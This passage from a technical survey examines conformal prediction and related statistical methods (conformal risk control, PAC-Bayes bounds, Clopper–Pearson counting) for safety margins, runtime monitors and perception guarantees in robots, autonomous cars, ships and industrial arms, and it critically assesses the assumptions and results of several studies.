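A second experiment by Lindemann and colleagues had this difficulty. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car had 30 seconds to cross an intersection with four pedestrians. It replanned twice a second, for a total of 60 steps. For lack of calibration data, the team divided α = 0.05 by 30 instead of 60, so the union bound over the full trip allows a failure rate of 10%. For each look-ahead time, they also used the smallest of the radii computed at different moments. Their simple model of the car's motion did not match the simulator, so they allowed the planner to violate the distance constraint at a penalty.

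The car violated the safety requirement in 1 of 100 test runs. This result is best treated as a direct test of the planner. If the 100 runs are independent, the failure probability at this intersection in this simulator is below 4.7% with 95% confidence. Lindemann and colleagues take the result as confirmation of their theorem, but the experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions.

A planner can fall back on breaching constraints at a high penalty or on keeping its previous plan. *Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) used both for a simulated robot that balances on a ball. Its predictor assumes that each obstacle will keep its current velocity. The radius calibrated for each step at 90% coverage grows from 1.7 centimetres at the current moment to 18 centimetres after one second and 61 centimetres after 2.5 seconds. In 30 random scenarios with two obstacles, the robot collided in 7 without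 the radii and in none with them. The radii made it take wider detours, with a median closest distance of 28 centimetres, compared with 13 for a planner that knew the obstacles' future positions.

Zero collisions in 30 runs still allows a collision probability of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence. The planner had to relax its constraints 329 of the 7,200 times it replanned, or about 11 times per run, so the condition that a path always exists probably failed in many runs. Each radius also covers only one step and one obstacle. In a 90-second run among three obstacles, the robot hit one of them even with the radii, compared with three collisions without them. The method also failed on very sharp or late turns, because the calibration data contained nothing like them.

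### Shrinking the margins

A large prediction error is not always dangerous. Suppose the model predicts that a pedestrian will wait at the kerb, but the pedestrian walks 3 metres away from the road. The standard method records an error of 3 metres and enlarges the radius for every future encounter, although no manoeuvre that looked safe became unsafe. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (Bao, Min and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by calibrating the set of safe manoeuvres directly.

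Their method starts with a family of sets of manoeuvres that shrink as a caution level λ rises. For example, the set at level λ could contain every manoeuvre that keeps its distance from all positions within λ of the prediction. The score for each recorded encounter is the lowest λ at which every manoeuvre in the set would have been safe. The conformal threshold of these scores is used as λ for new encounters. With probability at least 1 − α, all the manoeuvres in the resulting set are safe, so the planner may choose any of them. Bao and colleagues prove that this set always contains the set that the standard method gives with the same family.

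In the collision-avoidance simulation, a vehicle had to keep a minimum distance from an obstacle over ten time steps. With 200 calibration samples and a 90% safety target, the standard method permitted no manoeuvres in any test. The new method permitted at least one manoeuvre more often than both methods it was compared with, though it too sometimes returned an empty set, meaning no manoeuvre was permitted. The simulated obstacle occasionally jumped sideways by about a lane, which caused large prediction errors but little danger, and the new method has the most to gain under these conditions. It also used more of its error allowance, with sets that were entirely safe in close to 90% of tests. The standard method exceeded the target because an empty set counts as safe.

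Another way to find a path is to lower the required confidence where space is tight. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives every location and time a confidence value. This value is the fraction of calibration encounters whose largest prediction error was no greater than the distance from that location to the nearest predicted obstacle. The planner can accept 99% at one step and 99.9% at another. By the union bound, the risk of the whole path is at most the sum of the risks at each step, so 20 steps at 99.5% carry a total risk of at most 10%.

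However, their theorem assumes that each confidence value holds for the path the planner selects. As with the modular robots that choose the best-looking bound, this selection favours values that are too high. The planner also accepts lower confidence in cluttered scenes, where predictions may be worse. A team could test the selected paths on new encounters.

*SCORE* (2026) notes that the usual convex regions, such as discs, waste free space around obstacles with hollows. Adaptive methods, including *CoCoNav* (2026), adjust the threshold during operation as new errors come in.

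### Alarms for predicted violations

A safety margin changes the vehicle's path, whereas a runtime monitor leaves the controller unchanged and warns that the current trip may violate a safety requirement. Even a car that completes 99% of trips safely needs such a warning on the other 1%. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) built monitors for requirements such as "for the next two seconds, the aircraft stays at or above 750 metres". The requirements are written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating how a quantity must behave over time.

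A formula in this language has a robustness value, which is positive when the requirement holds and measures the margin by which it holds. If the lowest altitude in those two seconds is 810 metres, the robustness is 60 metres. The monitor computes this value from the predicted trajectory. In each calibration run, the score is the predicted robustness minus the true robustness, so a positive score means that the prediction overstated the robustness. If C is the conformal threshold of these scores, the monitor gives the all-clear only when the predicted robustness exceeds C. For example, if C is 40 metres and the predicted robustness is 60 metres, the monitor gives the all-clear because the prediction exceeds the threshold by 20 metres.

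Lindemann and colleagues call this the direct method. Their indirect method uses the union bound to put a radius around the predicted state at each time step, then computes the lowest robustness of any trajectory within those radii. It can show which part of a requirement might be violated, but it needs more data and is more conservative.

They tested both methods on a simulated F-16 performing a manoeuvre that prevents it from hitting the ground. A neural network predicted the altitude over the next 200 steps of 0.01 seconds each, with α set to 0.05. For 200 steps, the indirect method needs at least 3,999 calibration runs to give a finite radius. The team had 5,680, but still had to use the largest calibration error at each step as the radius. With the direct method, the prediction was too optimistic by more than C in 4 of 100 test runs. No run that either method cleared went on to violate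 the requirement.

The self-driving test used two neural-network controllers that steer a car around a long bend in CARLA. With only 200 calibration runs for each controller, the team evaluated just the direct method. One requirement limited the car's distance from the lane centre to 2.25. The other required the car, after any deviation of 1.25 or more, to return close to the centre within five seconds and stay there for another five.

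| Controller and requirement | Prediction error within C | Runs without a false all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning, lane limit | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Imitation learning, return to centre | 98 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Control barrier function, lane limit | 95 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Control barrier function, return to centre | 92 of 100 | 98 of 100 |

The 92 is below the 95% target, but with these sample sizes chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The last column includes runs in which the monitor raised an alarm, so a monitor that always raised one would score 100, and these counts do not measure false alarms.

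The 5% limits the chance that a trial gets the all-clear and then violates the requirement, not the chance of a violation among trials that got the all-clear. If only 20% of trials get the all-clear, as many as a quarter of those could still end in a violation (0.05/0.20 = 0.25). If violations occur in just 3% of all trials, a monitor that never raises an alarm also meets the 5% limit. A useful monitor therefore needs an α well below the ordinary failure rate, which requires more calibration data.

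The tests also checked each run at only one preset moment. A monitor that checks continuously has more chances to give a false all-clear. To cover a whole trip, the team could score each calibration run by its most over-optimistic prediction.

These monitors need measured states such as altitude or lane position, which a car steered directly from camera images may not provide. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) use recent images to predict the probability that such a car will stay safe for the next k frames. One version makes this prediction in a single step. Another first forecasts future images, or compressed versions of them, and then evaluates their safety. A conformal step adjusts the probabilities with the aim of calibrating them, so that the car stays safe in about 90% of the cases given a probability of 90%.

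The tests used a simulated racing car, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and small physical racing cars called Donkey Cars. Forecasting images before predicting safety worked better over long horizons, and predicting a calibrated probability was easier than predicting a plain "safe" or "unsafe". But calibration alone does not make an alarm useful. If 90% of runs are safe, a system that always predicts a 90% chance of safety is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a dangerous run from a safe one.

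### A ship encounter

Ships respond slowly, so their maneuvers have to be planned minutes ahead. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) uses velocity obstacles to do this. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would make a ship collide with another vessel if both kept their course and speed. The planner selects the permitted velocity closest to the ship's desired velocity. Constraints derived from COLREGs determine which side the ship passes on, and others keep it out of shallow water.

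Radar gives only an estimate of the other vessel's position and velocity. The method assumes that the error in each has a known limit, and enlarges the velocity obstacle to cover every combination of errors within those limits. If no permitted velocity remains, the planner stops the ship. Stopping takes time because the method also limits how quickly speed can change, and the vessels may still collide if the other one is heading for the ship's stopping point.

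Patil and colleagues take the two error limits as given. A team could calibrate them using data from the automatic identification system (AIS), through which ships broadcast their position, course and speed. For each of n recorded encounters, the team would take the radar estimates at the moment when the ship had to decide, extend them in a straight line for ten minutes, and compare the result with the other vessel's AIS track. One possible score is

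S is the largest value of (distance between true and predicted position) / (20 m + 0.2 m/s × τ) over all times τ up to ten minutes.

With 199 encounters and α = 0.05, the threshold is again the 190th smallest score. If that score is 2.5, the position limit is 2.5 × 20 = 50 metres and the velocity limit is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 metres per second. Together they allow for a position error of 50 metres at the start and 350 metres after ten minutes. In at least 95% of new encounters from the same source, averaged over calibration sets, the other vessel stays within this allowance for the full ten minutes. If the ship holds a velocity outside the enlarged obstacle, it avoids a collision in all of those encounters. The velocity limit covers changes of course as well as radar errors, because the score compares the prediction with where the vessel went.

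This calibration needs both an archive of AIS tracks and the radar estimates that the team's own ship would have made at the time. Many small boats carry no AIS transmitter, so the limits would not cover them. A 5% miss rate is also high for a ship that meets other vessels every day.

Patil and colleagues tested their method in two simulated encounters, not at sea, and did not calibrate their limits on AIS data. The first encounter had a ship approaching head-on, and the second added a ship crossing from starboard. Their own ship travelled at 10 metres per second and came no closer than 552 metres to another vessel in the first encounter and 597 metres in the second. They next plan to test the method on a simulation platform that Texas A&M University is developing with the American Bureau of Shipping.

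## Avoiding obstacles seen by cameras and depth sensors

A safety margin around a predicted position protects only the people and vehicles that the robot has detected. If a car's cameras miss a pedestrian, there is no predicted position to put a margin around and no prediction error to record in the calibration data. Many robots find obstacles with cameras or with depth sensors, which measure the distance to the nearest surface in each direction, and their calibration has to account for the obstacles they miss.

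### Why coverage of detected objects is not enough

An object detector is a neural network that draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. It produces many more boxes than there are objects, and the software discards those that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, which are boxes with no real object inside, but causes more missed objects.

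The simplest way to apply conformal prediction here is to pair each predicted box with the object it found, measure the errors in its edges, and enlarge new boxes accordingly. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) did this on three sets of driving images. They calibrated each of a box's four coordinates to 90% coverage, which by the union bound guarantees at least 60% coverage for the whole box. The observed coverage was between 69% and 75%. Scaling each margin by the network's estimate of its error made the boxes fit more closely.

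These percentages are shares of the detector's predictions, so objects the detector misses do not lower them. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians, and the enlarged boxes contain 95% of those 80. The reported coverage is 95%, but only 76 of the 100 pedestrians are inside a box.

A review of such methods by Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, finds that missed objects count towards a guarantee in only two cases. Either the team calibrates the confidence threshold on the rate of misses, or it keeps the threshold fixed and enlarges the boxes until they also cover the missed objects. Enlargement fails when an image has no boxes to enlarge. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) used enlargement to detect railway signals filmed from a driver's cab. According to Taylor and colleagues, two of its three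 detectors could not meet the error budget however large the boxes became.

### Conformal risk control

Split conformal prediction treats each trial as a success or a failure, so it can count missing one of ten pedestrians in an image the same as missing all ten. Conformal risk control instead uses a loss, such as the share of objects missed in an image, and keeps the average loss below a limit α.

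The method needs a setting λ that can only reduce the loss when it increases. For a detector, λ can be 1 minus the confidence threshold, because a lower threshold keeps more boxes. If Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration image i and B is the largest possible loss, the team chooses the smallest λ for which

[L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new image is then at most α. With 99 calibration images, α = 0.20 and a largest possible loss of 1 per image, the calibration losses may total at most 19, since (19 + 1)/100 = 0.20.

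*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) explains the extra B as a worst-case value for the unobserved loss on the new image. Suppose the team knew that loss and chose the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 images was within the budget. If the images are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at this λ is also within the budget. The λ the team actually uses is at least as large, because the team assumes the worst-case loss for the new image, and a larger λ cannot increase the loss.

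When every loss is 0 or 1, the formula gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction. In the earlier pedestrian example, with 19 encounters and α = 0.10, it allows one failure, which again selects the 18th smallest error. Allowing losses between 0 and 1 can make the margins much smaller. For the railway signals, boxes that had to cover each signal completely needed a stretch factor of 9.83. Limiting the share of each signal's area left uncovered instead reduced the factor to 1.56.

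The budget limits the average miss rate across images, so a detector can meet a 20% budget by missing one object in five in every image, or every object in one image out of five. The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, as marginal coverage does, so it may not hold for the particular set used.

### The false alarms that a miss budget costs

A team calibrating a detector has to choose a confidence threshold and how far to enlarge the boxes that pass it. The second choice depends on the first, because the threshold determines which boxes are kept. Andéol and colleagues' sequential conformal risk control (SeqCRC) calibrates the threshold first, and then the box margins and a set of possible labels for each object, all on the same images. To keep the guarantee valid, SeqCRC computes two thresholds. The detector uses the more cautious one, which includes the worst-case term B, and the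 team calibrates the margins with a slightly less cautious one that omits B.

In the SeqCRC experiments, the threshold step only counts boxes. An image with three pedestrians has no loss if the detector keeps at least three boxes, even if they are all around parked bicycles. Box location matters only in the next step, which matches each real object to its nearest box and calibrates the margin needed to cover it. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing, a 2% budget for the threshold step made one detector keep an average of 26 boxes per image. A more lenient loss, which measures how many boxes are missing, reduced this to 19. SeqCRC doesn't limit how many of the boxes kept are false alarms.

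When Taylor and colleagues repeated four of these experiments with a different detector, their enlarged boxes were much smaller than the published ones. In one experiment, the stretch factor was 1.24 instead of 4.54. They think the likely cause is a fault in the published software, which misplaces boxes when it processes images in batches. In a smaller test, processing eight images at a time raised their factor from 1.24 to 4.70. The location loss was close to its 5% limit in both the published run and the repeat. If they are right, calibration compensated for the misplaced boxes by enlarging them, so checking only the loss would not have revealed the fault.

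Taylor and colleagues then measured how many false alarms result from setting a miss budget in bad weather. They calibrated only the confidence threshold of an existing detector, YOLOv8x. The loss was the share of objects missed in each image, and the budget was 20%. A detection counted only if it overlapped the real object sufficiently and had the right label. On DAWN, a set of traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog when a single threshold was used for all weather. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept misses at about 19% in all of them, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

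On BDD100K, a large set of American driving images, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Calibrating on night images brought the misses back within the budget but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car could not drive if it braked for all of these, so a later stage, such as tracking objects across frames or comparing them with radar, would have to dismiss nearly all of them. The miss budget does not cover real objects that this stage dismisses by mistake.

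Even the lowest threshold could not have met a budget of 10%, because between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box at any score the detector reported. Separate thresholds also require the car to identify the conditions it is in, but the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably identify fog.

Taylor and colleagues propose letting the user choose how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss. A second model estimates the probability that each box contains a real object. If the user accepts 10 false alarms per avoided miss, the software keeps every box with a probability of at least 1/11, or 9.1%. If the probabilities are accurate, this minimises the expected total of errors, with each miss counted as 10 false alarms. In fog the probabilities were too low, and 17% of the boxes near the cut-off contained real objects. The rule does not yet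 carry a guarantee on misses, but Taylor and colleagues plan to add one with conformal risk control.

A miss in one image is not always dangerous, because the detector may find the same pedestrian in the next. But successive images are not independent, so calculating the chance of a collision from the allowed miss rate per image also requires data on whole encounters.

### Perceive with Confidence: one room as one trial

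In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) calibrated a detector so that the guarantee covers a robot's entire trip through a room. They describe their method as the first to provide such a guarantee for an existing detector in new environments while accounting for how the robot's movements affect what it sees.

Suppose a team drives a robot through many rooms, records the detector's errors along the way, and enlarges its bounding boxes to match. With larger boxes, the robot will take different paths and see the furniture from different angles, where the detector may make larger errors. The calibration data then no longer represent the conditions of use, a problem Dixit and colleagues call closed-loop distribution shift. They avoid it by calibrating on the worst error from any viewpoint in the room, which does not depend on the path.

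1. They created 400 simulated rooms, each 8 metres square, and placed one to five chairs at random in each.
2. In every room they ran the detector from the same 2,000 sampled robot configurations. The detector, 3DETR, draws three-dimensional boxes from depth data.
3. The score for a room is the smallest distance by which all the boxes must grow on every side so that, from every viewpoint, they contain all the visible chairs.
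4. They chose the threshold so that, with 99% confidence over the calibration rooms, at least 85% of new rooms would have a score below it. With 400 rooms, this means taking the 357th smallest score. Marginal coverage of 85% would need only the 341st.
5. In a new room, the robot enlarges every box by the threshold and plans around the result.

Missed objects count in this score. If the detector finds one chair but misses another in plain view, the first chair's box has to grow until it contains both. The threshold for the physical robot was 0.73 metres on each side, so a chair half a metre wide takes up almost 2 metres on the robot's map.

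As the robot moves, it can shrink the area it treats as occupied, avoiding only the places that every view so far has marked as occupied. In at least 85% of rooms, the enlarged boxes are correct from all 2,000 viewpoints at once, so in those rooms any spot that looks free from one viewpoint is free. This method would not be safe if the guarantee covered each view separately, because every additional view would be another chance to clear a spot wrongly.

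The planner treats hidden areas as unknown and enters only states from which it can still avoid a collision. If the boxes are correct, the robot does not collide, so the detector's 85% guarantee also applies to the whole trip. Any planner that is safe when its map is correct can be used. A stated limit on perception error like this one is called a perception contract, which a later section discusses.

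#### Results in simulation and on a walking robot

Dixit and colleagues compared the method with a baseline that averages errors over rooms and viewpoints. Because the detector does well from most viewpoints, the baseline enlarged the boxes by only 2 centimetres on the physical robot. In 100 new simulated rooms, a robot using the baseline mistook part of a chair for free space in 54% of rooms and collided in 14%. When they changed the planner to favour progress towards the goal, such mistakes rose to 64% of rooms, although collisions fell to 2%. With calibration on the worst viewpoint, the robot had no collisions with either planner and made mistakes in 0% and 2% of rooms. These rates are far below the permitted 15%, partly because the robot visits only a few of the viewpoints that determine the score.

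The team could also use some of its 400 rooms to adapt the detector to chairs. An even split between training and calibration reduced the enlargement to 0.64 metres, and the robot reached its goal in 94% of rooms. With 300 rooms for training and 100 for calibration, the enlargement rose to 0.93 metres and the success rate fell to 76%. With only 100 calibration rooms, meeting the 99% confidence requirement means using the 94th smallest score, which is much closer to the worst room's score.

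In the physical test, a four-legged robot crossed a room with 30 different arrangements of chairs. It was safe in 27 of them (90%), while the baseline made mistakes in all 30 and collided in half. By themselves, 27 safe runs in 30 would establish only that the safety rate is above about 76%, with 95% confidence.

#### Where the assumptions hold

Unlike the 100 simulated test rooms, the 30 physical arrangements did not come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. They contained four to eight real chairs instead of one to five simulated ones, and the researchers made some deliberately difficult, with narrow passages or hidden goals. All 30 were set up in the same room. The 90% result is encouraging evidence that the enlargement works outside simulation, but it does not follow from the theorem.

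The proof uses the worst error over every possible viewpoint, and Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check them all. They use the same 2,000 samples for calibration and planning, but a walking robot also takes readings between those points. The detector might miss a chair that is visible from one of these in-between points, and the score would not include this error. A denser sample would reduce the risk, but the proof gives no limit on how much the error can change between samples.

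The method also requires obstacles to stay still, because the robot keeps treating a spot as free after one clear view. This would be dangerous if a person could walk into that spot later. Dixit and colleagues leave moving obstacles to future work, so the method does not yet apply to a car in traffic.

An 85% guarantee still allows failure in about one room in seven. Raising it to 99% at the same confidence would take at least 459 rooms, and with that number, the boxes in every room would have to be enlarged as much as the worst room required. In the physical test, the enlarged boxes already left only 0.4 metres free in the narrowest passages, which were about 1.8 metres wide.

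Other methods score a whole run without covering every viewpoint. Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, calibrate the camera perception of a robot that follows another. They use the worst error over each trajectory and set separate thresholds for different parts of the camera's view, because errors grow near its edge. Their guarantee assumes that the same controller runs during calibration and use, so the method needs fresh calibration data if the new margins change how the robot drives. They have tested the method only in simulation.

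### A robot arm calibrated to 99.99%

A factory robot working next to a person needs a much lower failure rate. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) aim for performance level d, a common target for such robots that allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Their system uses cameras to estimate the positions of 13 of the person's joints and predicts how they will move over the next 0.4 seconds. It then draws a sphere around each predicted joint position, with a radius calibrated at 99.99%. The robot moves only if it can stop completely before its arm could touch any of the predicted body parts.

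The median volume of these predicted regions was 7.6 times smaller than under the usual industrial assumption that a person may move at 2 metres per second in any direction. To estimate the rate of dangerous failures, Thumm and colleagues multiplied three numbers:

failures per hour = checks per hour × P(a prediction fails) × P(contact, given a failed prediction).

The rate of dangerous failures was estimated by multiplying three factors. The robot makes 900,000 checks an hour, and the upper bound on the chance that any joint leaves its sphere during a prediction was 1.3%. To estimate the third factor, the chance that a failed prediction leads to dangerous contact, the researchers replayed the 436 failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot. They found four dangerous contacts in 265 billion replays, which puts that chance below about 8 in 100 billion. The product is 9.5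 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, just within the permitted limit, with a stated confidence of 99.999%.

This confidence depends on the number of independent samples. Each prediction uses 50 frames and shares 49 of them with the next prediction, so thousands of predictions may cover only a few movements. Thumm and colleagues therefore divide the number of test predictions by a measure of how long failures stay correlated, which is the same kind of correction as the design effect for frames from one drive.

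But they calibrated the spheres on half of one person's recordings and tested them on one other person. A 99.99% threshold needs at least 9,999 calibration samples, which one person can supply in under seven minutes at 25 frames a second. The correction accounts for correlation within a recording, but not for differences between people. The 265 billion placements are independent, but they all reuse the same 436 failures, so the result is precise only for the movements of the one person tested.

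The calculation also leaves out all test movements faster than 2 metres per second, and assumes that the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. The method assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, so it does not cover someone entering the workspace. Thumm and colleagues describe their figure as "necessary but not sufficient" for certification. Certification also requires protection against hardware and software faults, which their single-channel system lacks. They plan to repeat the evaluation on a larger and more varied set of movements.

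The main method calibrates each joint and time step separately, with 130 spheres per prediction. Calibrating on the largest score in each prediction, similar to the previous section's single score for a whole encounter, may give some margin. In one comparison, this reduced the calculated failure rate to 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The median volume was more than four times larger but still smaller than under the industrial assumption. This version has the same problem of too few people.

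### Training and bounding a whole policy

Calibration adds a margin to an already trained detector. PAC-Bayes control instead trains the entire policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into steering commands, and bounds how often it will fail in new environments. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) introduced the method for robots. The method uses the same environments for training and for computing the bound, which split conformal prediction does not allow. To account for this reuse, the bound includes a penalty that grows with how much the policy has learned from the data.

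Before seeing any data, the team chooses a probability distribution P₀ over policies, called the prior. Training produces a new distribution P, and the robot draws its policy at random from P. With confidence 1 − δ over the N training environments,

expected failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)].

KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P has moved from the prior. It is zero if training changes nothing. If the prior gives equal weight to 50 policies and training settles on one of them, it is ln 50, or about 3.9. With 1,000 environments and 99% confidence, the penalty is 6.6 percentage points in the first case and 8.0 in the second. Training minimises the whole right-hand side, so it moves P away from the prior only when doing so lowers the failure rate by more than it raises the penalty.

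Majumdar and colleagues tested this on a simulated ground robot that had to pass among 20 to 40 cylinders at 2.5 metres per second. Its depth sensor measured distances in 20 directions, and the policies were 50 simple rules for steering away from nearby obstacles. They computed the final bounds with a tighter version of the formula and estimated the true collision rate from 100,000 further environments.

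| Training environments | Bound on collision rate (99% confidence) | Estimated true collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

More data barely improved the policy but brought the bound much closer to the actual collision rate. When the researchers let training adjust the steering rule freely instead of choosing among 50 versions, training on 100 environments produced a better policy, with a collision rate of about 7.5%, but a worse bound of 22.4%. A policy with more freedom can move further from the prior, which loosens the bound. This is a difficulty for neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. In a separate test, Majumdar and colleagues trained the last layers of a neural network that chooses how a robot arm grasps objects. With 2,000 training objects, they guaranteed a success rate of at least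 70.6%.

They also trained a policy for a small drone, the Parrot Swing, in 1,000 simulated obstacle courses. The bound guaranteed that the drone would avoid collisions in at least 88.6% of new courses on average. In a netted area with real obstacles, it succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. The depth readings were still simulated, so the flights tested the steering policy and the model of the drone's flight, but not whether a real sensor would have detected the obstacles.

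The basic bound applies to environments from the same source as the training set. Majumdar and colleagues also derived a version that allows new environments to differ from the training environments, up to a limit the team has to specify in advance. For the ground robot with 5,000 environments, this version guaranteed 80.3% success with obstacles that could be larger than those in training, and the estimated true rate was 91.8%.

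PAC-Bayes bounds cover failures of the whole system, so they need no separate assumptions about viewpoints or which objects are visible. In principle, they could also cover moving obstacles if the training simulations reproduce how those obstacles behave. Majumdar and others later applied the same theory to detecting unfamiliar environments and predicting failures of robots that steer by camera. Dixit and colleagues, including Majumdar, observe that these methods require end-to-end training and a good prior. Changing the planner also requires a new bound for the whole policy, whereas the enlarged boxes in *Perceive With Confidence* remain valid with any safe planner that uses the same viewpoints.

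## Testing the finished system by counting failures

A team can bound the failure probability of a finished car, drone or ship without analysing its parts. It runs the whole system in trials that played no part in training or calibration, and counts the failures. The resulting limit on the failure probability is called a holdout bound. It covers perception, planning and control together, so the team needs no separate argument to connect perception errors with crashes. However, the bound requires i.i.d. trials and a correct label for each one, and showing that failures are very rare takes a very large number of trials.

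### When no trial fails

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A car that fails in 1% of trials gets through 299 of them without a failure 4.95% of the time, and a worse car does so less often. Suppose a team concludes from 299 clean trials that its car fails less than 1% of the time. If the car is no better than that, the team had at most a 5% chance of seeing the clean record that misled it. In general, n clean trials show with confidence 1 − δ that the failure probability is below ε if

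n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 6.9 million |

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure probability at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. Getting that limit below 1% takes 299 trials. Conformal prediction needs the same number to guarantee 99% coverage with 95% confidence, because in both cases the risk is that every trial misses the worst 1% of outcomes.

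An earlier example set a limit of one pedestrian collision per 2 million encounters. To show by counting that a car meets this limit, the team would need about 6 million encounters without a collision. At 20 encounters an hour, that would take one car 300,000 hours, or 34 years of non-stop driving.

The team must decide on the number of trials in advance. If it restarts the count after every failure without changing the car, it will eventually get 299 clean trials even if the car is unsafe. If it repairs the car, the new version needs its own trials. A team that tests 20 controllers on the same trials, and may use any that never failed, has 20 chances of being misled. By the union bound, it should replace δ with δ/20, which raises the number of trials from 299 to 597.

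### When some trials fail

A test with failures can still give a useful limit. The Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934, finds the failure probability at which the observed result would be just too good to be plausible. If k of n trials fail, the upper limit U is the solution of

P(at most k failures in n trials, if each fails with probability U) = δ.

With k = 0, this becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = δ, the formula for trials without failures. For a two-sided interval, the team allows an error probability of δ/2 for each limit. The method is conservative, meaning that the limits are correct at least as often as stated, whatever the true failure probability.

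To show a failure probability below 1% with 95% confidence, a team needs 299 trials if none fail, 473 if one fails, 628 if two fail and 1,049 if five fail. The team can't plan for 299 trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 473, because this gives the car two chances to pass. A car that fails in exactly 1% of trials would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The walking robot that Dixit and colleagues tested among chairs was safe in 27 of 30 runs, while the guarantee for its perception system was 85%. The lower limit of 76% given earlier is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, and the two-sided 95% interval runs from 73.5% to 97.9%. The observed 90% is therefore consistent with the claimed 85%, but also with a true rate of 80%, at which a robot would have a 12% chance of 27 or more safe runs. Establishing 85% from the runs alone would have required 19 safe runs out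 of 19, or about 150 runs with 90% of them safe. Even then, the chair arrangements would have to be drawn at random from one source, and the 30 in this test were not.

### Conformal prediction with pass-or-fail scores

Coppola and Mazo argue that it is a mistake to use calibration-conditional conformal prediction for counting failures, even though it also gives a PAC guarantee. In this approach, the team would score each trial 0 if it was safe and 1 if it was unsafe, and read the guarantee as a bound on the failure probability. Coppola and Mazo show why this is a mistake using an example with only two calibration trials.

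Conformal prediction here forecasts the outcome of the next trial as either "safe" or the uninformative "safe or unsafe". The example uses two calibration trials and sets the error rate α to at least 2/3, so the forecast is "safe" unless both trials failed. Vovk's theorem then guarantees, with confidence ε², that the forecast is right with probability at least 1 − ε.

Suppose ε is 0.6, so the forecast should be right at least 40% of the time, with 36% confidence. The system fails in 70% of trials. If one of the two calibration trials was safe and the other failed, the forecast is "safe", and the team may wrongly conclude with 36% confidence that the failure probability is at most 60%. The theorem still holds because both trials fail in 49% of calibration sets, and the forecast is then "safe or unsafe", which is always right but contains no information. The required 36% comes entirely from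 these forecasts.

Suppose a team plans 1,049 simulated flights and chooses α so that the forecast is "safe" if at most five of them crash. The theorem gives 99% coverage with 95% confidence. If 12 flights crash, the forecast becomes "safe or unsafe". The coverage guarantee still holds, but it would be wrong to report that the drone is 99% safe, because the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its crash probability is about 1.8%.

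Coppola and Mazo find this reasoning in three papers from 2024:

- *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, by Lin and Bansal, which bounds the error in a neural network's estimate of the states from which a system stays safe;
- *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, by Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal, which relies on the same framework;
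- *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, by Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, which derives the theorem again and claims that it reduces to the Clopper–Pearson interval for pass-or-fail data.

A flaw in the argument does not make every number in these papers wrong. Let J be the largest number of calibration failures for which the forecast is still "safe". The theorem connects J with ε and δ through the equation

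P(at most J failures in n trials, if each fails with probability ε) = δ.

If J is the number of failures the team observed, this is the Clopper–Pearson equation, and ε is the correct upper limit. Vincent and colleagues are therefore right that the formulas match in this case. Coppola and Mazo object that Lin and Bansal let the error rate depend on the calibration data, which the conformal theorem does not allow. They are right that the theorem, which fixes J in advance, does not prove the limit. The limit can still be correct, because the Clopper–Pearson method allows it to depend on the observed count.

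The team can also validly use a J fixed in advance by running an ordinary binomial test. It claims a limit of ε if at most J trials fail, and claims nothing otherwise. The claim is false only if the true failure probability exceeds ε yet at most J trials fail, which has a probability of at most δ. In the two-trial example, the team would make a false claim 51% of the time, within the 64% allowed at a confidence of 36%.

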